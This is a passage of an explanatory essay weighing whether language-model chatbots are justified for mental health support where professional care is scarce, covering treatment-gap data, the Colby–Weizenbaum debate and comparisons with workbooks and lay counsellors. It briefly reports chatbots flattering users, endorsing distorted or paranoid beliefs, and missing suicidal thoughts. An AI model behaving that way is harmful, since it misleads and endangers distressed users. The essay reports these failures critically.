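# Language models for mental health support where professional care is scarce: the case for comparing them with the best available alternative

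## The shortage of mental health care and the chatbots people use instead

Mental health chatbots are computer programs that talk with people about their distress. The newest run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and will respond to almost anything a person types, at any hour, for little or no money. Psychiatrists, psychologists and counsellors are hard to find in most places and almost impossible to find in the poorest countries. Clinicians, developers and lawmakers disagree about whether to compare chatbots with a competent professional or with whatever help the user would otherwise get. Which comparison is fair depends a good deal on how scarce care is and why.

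### The treatment gap

More than a billion people live with a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025). The treatment gap is the share of them who receive no treatment. Its size depends on what counts as treatment. A systematic review, *Mental health service coverage and gaps among adults in Europe*, distinguishes between people who have contact with a service, people who get treatment, and people whom the treatment helps.

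Even in high-income countries, only a third of people with major depressive disorder get any mental health treatment, according to WHO. Fewer get treatment that is "minimally adequate", meaning a month of medication plus four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy. About 27% of people with depression in high-income countries get this much, compared with 9% worldwide and under 3% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, the worldwide figure is below 5%. This standard doesn't measure whether patients felt better afterwards. Neither does the stricter one used by Daniel Vigo of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues, which requires care to be consistent with clinical guidelines. In surveys of nearly 57,000 people between 2001 and 2019, only 6.9% of mental and substance use disorders received treatment that met this stricter standard, according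 to HealthDay's *Few Individuals With Mental, Substance Use Disorders Receive Guideline-Consistent Treatment* (2025).

High-income countries report treating 71% of people with psychosis, the group of conditions that involve delusions and hallucinations, while low-income countries report treating 12%. WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the data, instead gives over 50% and under 10%, and adds that only 22 countries supplied enough information for an estimate. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but nobody doubts that high-income countries treat a larger share of people.

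Staffing explains much of the difference. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), a survey of health ministries in 144 countries, gives these medians:

| Country income group | Psychiatrists per 100,000 people | All specialised mental health workers per 100,000 | Government mental health spending per person (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Lower-middle | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.34 |
| Upper-middle | 1.7 | 19.3 | 2.35 |
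| High | 7.0 | 67.2 | 65.89 |

The median low-income country has one psychiatrist for every million people. The survey probably undercounts private practitioners, and it leaves out general doctors and nurses who also treat depression, so the true supply of help is somewhat larger than the table shows. But no plausible correction would eliminate a seventyfold difference in psychiatrists. Only 75 countries, eight of them low-income, reported their spending.

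Rich countries also have shortages. At the end of 2025, about 137 million Americans lived in areas that the federal government designates as short of mental health professionals, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, and those areas had 27% of the practitioners they needed. An area generally qualifies when it has at least 30,000 people per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high, as Becker's Behavioral Health explains. One psychiatrist per 30,000 people is 3.3 per 100,000, less than half the median for high-income countries, so an area can have too many psychiatrists to qualify and still have long waits. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, cites a national study in which only 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Nearly half of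 Americans with a mental health condition go without treatment, according to a workforce report by the advocacy group Inseparable, summarised in BenefitsPRO's *only four states meet more than half of mental health care demand* (2026).

### Why people go without

People go without care partly because there are too few clinicians, but also because they can't pay, live too far from a clinic, are ashamed, or don't want treatment. A cheap program on a phone gets around some of these obstacles much better than others.

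Cost is a particular barrier to talking treatments. In 28% of the countries that answered WHO's survey, patients pay more than half the price of psychological therapy themselves, compared with 14% for inpatient care. Among high-income countries, 80% report offering medication for mental health conditions in primary care, but only 30% report offering psychosocial help there, so a patient may well be able to get medication but not talking treatment. *From promise to practice* (El Hajj, Nsouli and colleagues, 2026) cites a national study in Lebanon in which 32.7% of children and adolescents screened positive for a psychiatric disorder. It reports that only 5% of those affected had sought professional help, and that the main obstacles were cost and a lack of services.

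National averages are misleading because many people live far from a psychiatrist. The Philippines has about 409 psychiatrists, or 0.38 per 100,000 people, and more than half of them practise in the capital region, according to *An Analysis of Psychiatric Workforce Distribution in the Philippines*. Grohol reports that 65% of non-metropolitan US counties have no practising psychiatrist.

Stigma keeps some people from looking for help, and a machine may have an advantage here. Grohol cites an experiment in which participants disclosed more, including symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, to a computer agent than to a human interviewer.

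Then there are the people who don't think they need treatment, and they are the largest group. Take 100 adults with major depressive disorder from the WHO's household surveys in 21 countries, which *Care pathways for people with major depressive disorder* summarises. Fifty-seven of them felt a need for treatment. About 40 made at least one visit to someone who might help, and 16 or 17 received minimally adequate care. The biggest single loss, 43 people, comes before anyone has tried to book an appointment. The University of British Columbia draws the same conclusion from Vigo's study, where failure to recognise the need was the biggest barrier to effective treatment. Even people who do recognise a need often think they should cope alone. In the US government's survey for 2025, 82.5% of those who felt an unmet need for substance use treatment gave this as a reason for not getting it, according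 to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and addiction. (Drink and drugs may be a special case, so the figure is only suggestive for depression.)

Some of the 43 may have had symptoms too mild to need treatment. Others may have felt too ashamed to admit a need, or had never seen anyone treated for depression, in which case the scarcity of care is part of the reason they didn't want any. Either way, training more therapists would most help the people who drop out between the first visit and adequate care, and would help the rest much less. The treatment gap also doesn't measure how many people would welcome a chatbot.

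Chatbots are also least available where care is scarcest. According to WHO, 27% of people in low-income countries had an internet connection in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Proposals to address the global shortage with chatbots therefore apply mostly to underserved people who are already online.

### How chatbots produce their replies

Up to one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States has used generative AI for mental health advice, according to a nationally representative survey cited in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

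A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software splits the conversation so far into tokens, and a very large neural network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose someone has written that they lost their job and can't sleep, and the reply so far reads "That sounds". The network might give "exhausting" a probability of 30%, "really" 25% and "hard" 20%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one at random, roughly in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning in the same way before the reply the user sees.

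The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to a helpful tone. This training does not guarantee that the model's statements are true, and models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucinations. Because people tend to like answers that agree with them, training on their ratings also encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Grohol considers sycophancy harder to detect than hallucination in a therapeutic setting. A user can look up a wrong claim about a drug, but has no such check on a reply that warmly endorses the user's distorted belief.

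Scripted chatbots avoid both problems by using replies that people wrote in advance instead of generating new ones. The program selects a reply by rules or by matching the user's words. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in 1966 to imitate a therapist, assembled its replies from fixed patterns, and for most of the last two decades mental health chatbots similarly delivered fixed exercises. Clinicians can read every line before release. But these programs work poorly when users raise something the writers didn't foresee, and someone with an unusual problem may get an irrelevant reply.

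General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can follow a conversation from insomnia to a custody dispute to a question about medication. El Hajj and colleagues describe the choice between these chatbots and structured programs as a trade-off between flexibility and control. A chatbot's designers can't review its replies beforehand because the model generates them during the conversation. Grohol argues that a general model has no defined clinical scope, safety protocol or clinical oversight. That is too strong for the large commercial products, which direct users in crisis to hotlines, but it fairly describes what they were built for. They weren't designed around a course of treatment, and no clinician follows up with users.

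Purpose-built chatbots also use language models, but their developers try to narrow what the models produce. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of such systems. In twelve, the developers fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller set of relevant text, such as counselling dialogues. Nine relied on prompts, which are standing instructions that set the chatbot's role and limits. Some systems retrieve passages from an expert-checked library and have the model rephrase them. Others filter messages before they reach the model. Therabot, for example, combines models fine-tuned on expert-curated transcripts of therapy sessions with a separate program that screens each message for signs of crisis. In another system, a message about suicide bypasses ChatGPT and triggers a prewritten reply with crisis lines.

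The review found weaker safeguards than the label "purpose-built" suggests. Human oversight was limited, most protocols for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped, and the documented failures included missed suicidal thoughts. Both Grohol and El Hajj and colleagues also use "purpose-built" for programs that are largely scripted. Grohol's main example of a successful trial is Woebot, which at the time delivered prewritten replies. A scripted program's good results and safety record are weak evidence about a program that composes its own replies.

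Most of the chatbots in the review deliver some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a short, structured talking treatment that addresses how a person's thoughts, feelings and actions affect each other. The therapist helps the client test gloomy or frightening thoughts against the evidence and change habits that prolong the distress, such as staying in bed or avoiding people.

### How researchers measure whether someone is better

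Most trials of chatbots rely on short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions about symptoms of depression, such as low mood, loss of interest, and problems with sleep or appetite; the last is about thoughts of death or self-harm. For each, the person marks how often the problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", giving a total between 0 and 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, and the usual cut-off for a probable case is 10. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven questions about anxiety, scored the same way, with a maximum of 21. Mild anxiety starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15, and the usual cut-off is again 10.

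Neither questionnaire makes a diagnosis. A parent with a newborn can score several points for tiredness and broken sleep without being depressed. People in a trial also usually know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, so their hopes for it can influence their answers.

A falling symptom score doesn't prove that the chatbot helped. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better two months later whatever they did. A randomised trial accounts for this by assigning people by chance to the chatbot or a control group. With enough participants, the two groups are likely to start out similar, so the control group shows how people would have fared without the chatbot. The result depends heavily on whether the control group gets a place on a waiting list or some other form of help. Dropout also matters a great deal, because the remaining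 scores can look too good if the people who gave up on the chatbot also skip the last questionnaire.

To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers convert the result into an effect size:

effect size = (control group's average − chatbot group's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose both groups begin with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. After eight weeks, the control group averages 12 and the chatbot group 10, with an SD of 5. The effect size is (12 − 10) ÷ 5 = 0.4. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, so this would be a small to moderate benefit. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the chatbot group score better than the control group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference.

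In this example, the chatbot group improved by five points, but three of those came with time alone, and the group's average is still at the cut-off for probable depression. The effect size also depends on who took part. If the participants' symptoms had been more similar, with an SD of 4, the same two-point benefit would have given an effect size of 0.5. The effect size also compares averages, so a few people in the chatbot group could still have become much worse.

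## The argument from the best available alternative

### Colby's hospitals and Weizenbaum's objection

Psychiatrists were proposing computer therapy as an answer to scarcity in the 1960s. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had earlier worked at a big state hospital where patients were lucky to get one session a month with a therapist, according to the podcast 99% Invisible. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) described a program that held typed conversations with people about their problems. They wrote that if the program proved beneficial, hospitals short of therapists could use it widely, and one computer with many terminals could handle "several hundred patients an hour". They expected human therapists to keep their jobs and get more done.

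The program wasn't good. Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982) later recounted in *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* that almost everyone who tried it felt annoyed or frustrated because it often failed to answer pertinent questions. Colby's case therefore depended heavily on how little the hospitals offered.

The proposal shocked Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and had worked with Colby for a while. He explained why in the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. He had thought that one person could help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the other's experience of them and understanding them through empathy. ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum asked what a psychiatrist who takes that for therapy must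 think he is doing with his own patients.

Evidence could in principle answer this objection. If patients reliably recovered after talking to a program, empathy would matter less than Weizenbaum supposed. Elsewhere in the book, he also tied his warning to what was known at the time. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his view that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

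But Weizenbaum went further when the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy reviewed the book and couldn't see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and, he added, the surgeon. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of humanity would be "prohibitively costly to human culture", an objection that no improvement in symptoms could have answered.

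McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, recalls the quarrel from her time as an assistant at Stanford. Weizenbaum said that humans should be listening to other humans' troubles. Colby answered that this was exactly his point, because nobody was available to listen. McCorduck sided with Colby and later made an enemy of Weizenbaum, so she is hardly a neutral witness. Selmi and colleagues report that Colby also answered the charge of dehumanisation in 1967, writing that it was dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into state hospitals and that computers might help to rehumanise them.

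Colby thought dignity should also be judged by comparison. Talking to a machine may degrade a patient somewhat, but a month on a ward with nobody to talk to may well degrade him more. This reply doesn't address Weizenbaum's worry about culture, which extends to people who never use the program, because Colby compared the two situations only for the patient.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, also at Stanford, was less sure than either of them. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he asked whether anyone could show that computer therapy worked and was worth its cost. He was sceptical but wouldn't rule it out, because patients do most of the work of understanding themselves and a machine might help them much as reading a book does. He meant the comparison in the machine's favour, but it raises the possibility that a book would help just as much.

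By the early 1980s, researchers who built therapy programs were routinely appealing to the scarcity of care. Selmi and colleagues quote two of them, John Greist and Marjorie Klein, who complained that critics were "often blind to" understaffed hospitals and clinics that sorted patients for treatments they often couldn't get. Greist later told Psychiatric Times that his behaviour therapy program reduced obsessive-compulsive symptoms at least as much as medication did, but substantially less than the best therapists could, and that fewer than 10% of people could get to those therapists. Many of the other 90% could presumably get medication, though, so even in Greist's example the alternative to the program was often medication.

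### Mollick's best available human

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed a general version of the idea in *The Best Available Human Standard*, an October 2023 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would solve a problem better than the best human who could actually help there. His main examples were a would-be founder with no experienced co-founder and a manager with no access to a coach. Both would still make their own decisions and could ignore bad advice, so Mollick thought the risk of experimenting with AI was manageable. Even in these cases, he claimed only "hints and intuitions" that AI met the standard.

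Mollick considered mental health riskier, along with education and health care, and wrote that the AI of the time could not do any of the three "well or safely, yet". He also made the case for trying: "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." He noticed that people were already using chatbots as therapists without waiting for guidance, and that start-ups with little expertise were building products for them, sometimes without proper safeguards. He wanted professionals to find out quickly where the tools worked and where they failed, before users got so used to them that they stopped listening to experts.

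Anyone who quotes the line about nobody to defend a chatbot should also quote the caution. The caution is dated, because Mollick was writing about GPT-4 in 2023 and people now use far more capable models. But a more capable model isn't necessarily safer with a suicidal user, and his verdict can't settle the matter for either side.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

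1. Some people in distress cannot get professional care.
2. The right test of a chatbot for such a person is whether their expected outcome is better with it than with the best help they would otherwise have.
3. For many of these people the chatbot does better, even after counting its harms.
4. Offering the chatbot does not worsen anyone's other options.

Therefore its use is justified for those people, even if an expert would help them more.

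Colby had already made most of this argument in his proposal. He cited a shortage of therapists, made the method's use conditional on its proving beneficial, and said that the therapists would stay. He assumed that the method should be compared with the available alternative, and Weizenbaum attacked that assumption.

The premise that some people cannot get care is hardly disputed, but it covers fewer people than the treatment gap does. Of the 100 adults with depression in the WHO's household surveys, 43 felt no need for treatment. Some of those 43 could have had treatment if they had asked, and the argument as it stands doesn't apply to them. It does apply to some people who will get care eventually. Grohol reports a median wait of 67 days for a psychiatrist, during which people have only whatever help they can find. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health, a contributor to the American Academy of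 Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, cites an eleven-year gap between first symptoms and first treatment. She has a product to sell, but the point about time is sound, because a chatbot might be the best help available tonight and still be a poor choice in three months.

The "expected outcome" in the comparative test is the average of all possible outcomes for the person, weighted by their likelihood. That average includes even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a conversation ends in a suicide, although this would barely change a trial's mean PHQ-9 score. Some people reject the test itself because they believe, as Weizenbaum did, that certain kinds of help are wrong to offer even when they leave the recipient better off.

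Trials and records of harm are needed to determine whether chatbots do better, and the answer probably differs between groups of patients. The legal scholar Hank Greely, writing for the American Academy, thinks AI might prove miraculous for some groups and disastrous for others. He would consider adolescents with anorexia, older people with delusions and adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder separately. The third premise uses the word "many", so it could be true even if chatbots were disastrous for some groups.

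The last premise is about two kinds of loss. A user who finds the chatbot tolerable may stop looking for a therapist or never start. Other people may lose out too, for instance if a clinic leaves a counsellor's post vacant because patients now have an app. The evidence so far is mostly about users. In one study of short, structured chatbot exercises, which its co-author describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, participants became more interested in traditional therapy. That is encouraging about whether users will keep looking for a therapist, but it doesn't show whether clinics will leave posts vacant.

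### What a chatbot has to beat

"Better than nothing", "better than the best available human" and "as good as a therapist" are different standards, and people often switch from one to another. In an invented example, Ana scores 15 on the PHQ-9 and can't get a therapist. The table gives her expected score after eight weeks with each kind of help, where lower is better. With a chatbot, her expected score is 10.

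| Standard | Help the chatbot has to match or beat | Ana's expected score with that help | Does the chatbot pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than nothing | None | 12 | Yes |
| Best available human | Weekly talks with a friend | 11 | Yes |
| Best available alternative of any kind | A CBT workbook | 9 | No |
| As good as a therapist | Weekly therapy | 7 | No |

The chatbot is better than any human Ana can reach, but she would be better off with the workbook. Mollick's standard does not account for this because it compares AI only with people. Someone with no human help available may still have access to books, scripted programs, meditation apps and medication. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* uses mental health apps as the baseline for chatbots because the apps serve a similar function and researchers have studied them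 for over a decade.

A workbook may also be safer. Daniel Barron, another contributor to the American Academy's publication, rates the risk if an AI tool fails as low when it delivers workbook content and moderate when it converses with the patient. An unhelpful workbook can waste a reader's time, but it won't agree with her that her family is plotting against her. So a chatbot might reduce symptoms as much as a workbook on average and still be the worse option once harms are included.

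The available alternatives also include other chatbots. Mollick did ask about the best available AI, but in 2023 people had little choice. He noted that GPT-4 was free in about 169 countries and that practically everyone had access to the same model. People can now choose from many products with different safeguards. If Ana could just as easily open a chatbot that handles talk of suicide properly, she would have no reason to use a careless one merely because it is better than talking to no one.

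The best-available standard should therefore be stated more broadly than Mollick stated it. A chatbot is worth using if it does better than the best help the person can otherwise get, human or not. This is still ambiguous, because the help a person could get may not be the help they would get. Suppose the workbook is in Ana's local library but she would never borrow it. Her realistic alternative is then no help at all, and the chatbot improves on that by two points. When Ana is deciding for herself, she ought to consider the workbook, because she can choose to use it. A company or health ministry trying to predict how a chatbot will affect thousands of people like her has to ask what they would have done without it.

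"As good as a therapist" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which therapist. Greist measured his program against the best. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Weizenbaum quotes in Computers and People, conceded in 1975 that no program was adequate for psychiatric use, but added that the same could be said of some human psychotherapists. He imagined rows of terminals like telephone booths, at a few dollars a session. Researchers also differ in what they compare. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared language models' answers to real questions with therapists' written answers to the same questions. The models' answers rivalled the therapists' in perceived quality, but the authors warn that nobody knows how such ratings translate into clinical results, and that their findings don't show that models can substitute for professional care. For someone who can't get a therapist,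 such comparisons don't settle much, whichever way they come out.

### The case for comparing with effective treatment

Many clinical researchers nevertheless want chatbots tested against existing effective treatments. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing in the American Academy's publication, observes that trials against a waiting list almost always show that "something is better than nothing", a result he finds "interesting but not fully satisfying". Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, writes there that the gold standard should ultimately be an evidence-based treatment delivered by human providers. His team's first trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which he defends as a necessary early step. A psychologist writing in INSEAD Knowledge points out that the status quo chatbots replace is often "nothing", but he also wants researchers to compare them with existing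 treatments as well as with doing nothing.

Testing a product against an established treatment gives doctors and insurers a fixed standard for comparing one product with another. People's alternatives vary from town to town and from year to year, so a company can make almost any product look useful by testing it on people who have no other help. Comparison with an established treatment also shows how much better off patients could be.

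Still, it addresses a different question from the one Ana faces. A clinic that could send a patient to either a therapist or a chatbot needs to know which works better. If the therapist would lower her score by three more points, the clinic should choose the therapist. Someone who lives four hours from the clinic learns from the same result only how much more a therapist would have helped her. Jacobson accepts that several comparisons are useful, but he considers those with other digital tools less informative because such tools have little clinical effect. This seems backwards for the scarcity argument. Many people have only weak tools, and if those tools are really so weak, a good chatbot should easily outperform them.

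One trial can answer both questions if it has enough groups. Levenson would compare the chatbot with a human treatment, a minimal treatment and cheap, low-tech self-help. Four decades ago, Selmi and colleagues planned a similar trial that would assign volunteers with mild to moderate depression to one of three groups. The first would work through six to eight sessions with MORTON, a CBT program that relied largely on multiple-choice questions. The second would see a human therapist who followed a similar protocol. The third could ask for up to two hours of supportive conversation with a therapist over six weeks, which is close to what an overstretched clinic might offer. Selmi and colleagues also mention a study of phobias that compared a computer with a human therapist and a self-help manual, so Lederberg's comparison with a book had already been made.

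### Products that invite one comparison and claim another

What companies tell their customers complicates the dispute. Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, looked at how companies presented three mental health chatbots and found that all three avoided the word "therapist". Woebot's website called it "your personal mental health ally", but also said "There's no such thing as appointments or waiting rooms here", which makes sense only as a comparison with a therapist's office. The organisation behind Tess made the comparison explicit, advertising support "98% cheaper than face-to-face therapy" and saying that most people preferred it to traditional therapy.

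The name of one Character.ai bot, "Licensed CBT Therapist", invites comparison with a professional. The bot had accumulated nearly 20 million chats, according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025).

Such advertising matters to the argument because it influences who uses the product. For someone who could pay for therapy but chooses the cheaper chatbot, the realistic alternative is a therapist. A company that attracted this person by promising 98% off can't defend its product by pointing to people who have no one to turn to. If its defence is that care is scarce, it ought to seek customers who lack care and tell the others that a therapist would probably help them more.

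Grodniewicz and Hohol also identify a bad inference that is common in chatbot marketing, which they call the efficacy overflow argument. It holds that a chatbot is evidence-based because it draws on the principles of a therapy that has good evidence behind it. But that evidence comes from trained therapists who met their clients one to one over many sessions, and it may not carry over to a program that borrows the techniques. Defenders of chatbots sometimes seem to make a similar mistake when they argue from the shortage of therapists. The shortage lowers the standard a chatbot has to meet, but it isn't evidence that any particular chatbot meets it.

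### What a person, a company and a state may conclude

The argument's conclusion, that use is justified "for them", is modest. People draw at least three conclusions from it: that a person may sensibly use a chatbot, that a company may offer one, and that a state should license or fund one. Each needs more justification than the one before.

The argument works fairly well for one person deciding what to do this evening. Her choice has almost no effect on clinics' budgets, so she can ignore most of the worry about other people's options. She can ask whether the chatbot is likely to help her more than the other things she could try, and whether it will put her off looking for a therapist. But she has to know which group she belongs to. A man who is miserable after losing his job can probably judge whether a conversation left him feeling better or worse, while someone who is starting to believe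 that his neighbours are spying on him will find it hard to notice that the chatbot has been agreeing with him.

Some people will choose a chatbot even when they could see a therapist. *An AI therapist can't really do therapy*, a therapist's piece in Psychotherapy Notes, agrees that AI cannot truly empathise or understand, but argues that from the client's perspective it is in many ways better than a human. That may be right, and adults are entitled to their preferences. But this argument rests on preference and doesn't depend on care being scarce.

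A company can't choose its users one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1,000 people take up a chatbot. For 600 of them the realistic alternative is nothing, and each ends up two points better off on the PHQ-9. The other 400 would otherwise have seen a counsellor, and each ends up three points worse off. Each of the 600 was right to use the chatbot, but the gains and losses both total 1,200 points, so the company has done no good on balance. It might do better by directing the 400 to a counsellor, which is why the fourth premise matters much more to a company than to a single user. Unlike its users, the company could also build a safer version of the product, and showing that the existing one is better than nothing does not excuse it from doing so.

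Burley, Hughes and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to government regulation in *The Ethics of Automating Therapy*, a white paper for a think tank that favours technological progress. They write that regulators "should welcome" AI and chatbots in mental health care, partly because many parts of the world are short of providers. Their conditions include privacy safeguards, continuous monitoring and research on whether a relationship with a chatbot can do as much good as one with a human counsellor. They also point out that tens of thousands of apps escape regulatory scrutiny by not claiming to be medical therapies, and they ask whether an app that offers daily affirmations should need a clinical trial.

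However, a government could "welcome" chatbots by permitting, licensing or funding them. If it only declines to ban them, it needs little more than the case for letting adults use them. If it licenses one as a treatment, doctors may start to recommend it to patients who could have had something better, so the government also needs evidence about those patients. Funding needs the strongest case because the money has other uses. The median low-income country spends four cents per person on mental health, or about $400,000 for a population of ten million. A ministry with that budget would have to show that a chatbot does more good than spending the same money on, say, training lay counsellors, who have no professional degree but learn to deliver a brief psychological treatment under supervision.

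An individual can't change the shortage of care, but the government partly determines how severe it is through its yearly budget. What these people would otherwise get therefore depends partly on the government's own decisions.

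## What people would have without a chatbot

A person's realistic alternative is the help, if any, that they would in fact get without the chatbot, which may be less than they could get. Nobody can observe what one particular person would have done otherwise, so estimates have to deal in probabilities. Take Ana again, whose expected PHQ-9 score after eight weeks was 10 with the chatbot, 12 with no help, 11 with a friend, 9 with a workbook and 7 with a therapist. Suppose that of 100 people like her, 60 would do nothing, 25 would talk to a friend, 10 would work through the book and 5 would find a therapist after all. Without the chatbot, their average score would be:

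0.60 × 12 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.05 × 7 = 11.2

The chatbot would bring that average down to 10, an improvement of 1.2 points rather than the 2 points that a comparison with no help suggests. Fifteen of the 100 people would do worse with it. This calculation assumes that people choose one kind of help and drop the rest, which is often wrong, because a person can talk to both a friend and a chatbot. When people add the chatbot to other help, the fair comparison is between that help with and without the chatbot.

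The care people are willing to use can also change, sometimes at little cost. Breza et al. (2026), in *Financial Incentives, Health Screening, and Selection into Mental Health Care*, offered college students in India small incentives to make an appointment, along with personal feedback from a screening questionnaire. The combination raised appointments by 21 percentage points among students with symptoms and made no difference among students without them. A university that could do the same shouldn't assume its students will stay reluctant to seek care when it decides whether to offer them a chatbot.

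### Recovery without treatment

Many people with depression get better without treatment. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times*, a study of primary care in Chile, cites a meta-analysis of patients with undiagnosed depression. About a quarter had recovered within three months, a third within six months and half within a year. Among young people with depression or anxiety who received no specific treatment, 54% recovered within a year, according to *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*. Recovery there meant symptoms fell below a cut-off, so some of the 54% may still have felt fairly low.

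If 10,000 people with untreated depression started using a chatbot today, about 2,500 would recover within three months even if the chatbot did nothing. But about half would still be depressed after a year.

The people who got no treatment in these studies presumably still had friends, relatives and the internet, so their recovery rates already include whatever good those did.

### Friends, search engines, books and crisis lines

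Much of what a therapist provides is attention. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate from trials of supportive therapy, in which the therapist listens without teaching any particular technique. By that estimate, nearly a third of patients' improvement came from spontaneous recovery and nearly half from factors that talking treatments share, such as contact with a sympathetic listener, which leaves roughly a fifth for specific techniques. A good friend can presumably provide some of the listening, but friends get tired and have their own troubles.

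Not everyone has such a friend. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. One felt safer with a chatbot than with friends or therapists. A woman in China had nobody to talk to about cutting off contact with her parents, because people are supposed to stay loyal even to violent parents.

Many people would search the web. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March, and 68% had used a search engine in the past year to find information about their physical or mental health. Many search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so the alternative to a chatbot may be a shorter answer from a similar model. Online forums offer replies from people who have been through the same thing, but often nobody checks whether the advice is good.

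A self-help book teaches one method step by step, as long as the reader keeps going. Researchers have begun to test chatbots against workbooks. A crisis line connects the caller with a person, which matters most when someone may be about to hurt themselves, but it isn't designed to treat months of depression, and some calls go badly. A 24-year-old Czech woman told Siddals and colleagues that she had turned to a chatbot after her local crisis line "didn't help me at all". The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. One interview can't establish how often crisis lines fail, but a chatbot that gives a user a hotline number may be sending her back to help she has already tried.

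### Guided digital programs

Some online programs teach self-help exercises while a person checks in with the user from time to time. WHO has developed one for young people around a scripted chatbot. *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* describes the version used there, in which the chatbot, called Salam, teaches CBT techniques in ten lessons of about 20 minutes each. Salam follows a decision tree and does not use a language model.

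In *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents*, Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 344 distressed young adults to either the chatbot program Salam with five brief weekly support calls or enhanced usual care, meaning the help people would normally get with some additions. The trial's protocol, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*, set the age range at 18 to 21 and included Syrian refugees. Three months after treatment, the effect size was 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.61 means that about 73% of the Salam group had milder depression than the control group's average. Participants with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest.

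This is a strong result, especially since the control group also got some help. But everyone who used Salam in the trial also received calls, which may have contributed a good deal to the benefit. Step-by-Step, another WHO program, had small to medium effects in two trials in Lebanon, where trained helpers without specialist qualifications contacted each user for 15 minutes a week. In a trial with Syrian refugees in Egypt, researchers replaced the weekly contact with help on request. *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees* reports that the effects were smaller and slightly more people dropped out. The trials took place in different countries, so the lack of weekly contact may not explain the whole difference.

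The Jordan trial therefore supports a scripted program with a human on the phone, but it's weak evidence for having people use a language model without human support. If anything, it makes the case for language models harder to make, because a young Jordanian who can get Salam and the calls has a good alternative that a new chatbot would have to beat.

### Lay counsellors

Some of the best evidence for lay counselling comes from Zimbabwe. *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a program there called the Friendship Bench, at a time when the country had only ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. Patients met a lay counsellor on a bench in a quiet spot outside their clinic. The counsellors were all women, with an average age of 53, ten years of schooling and nine days of training. Over six sessions,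 the counsellor helped the patient list her problems, choose one, such as unemployment, and agree on a plan for dealing with it. Patients could also join a support group whose members talked while they crocheted bags to sell.

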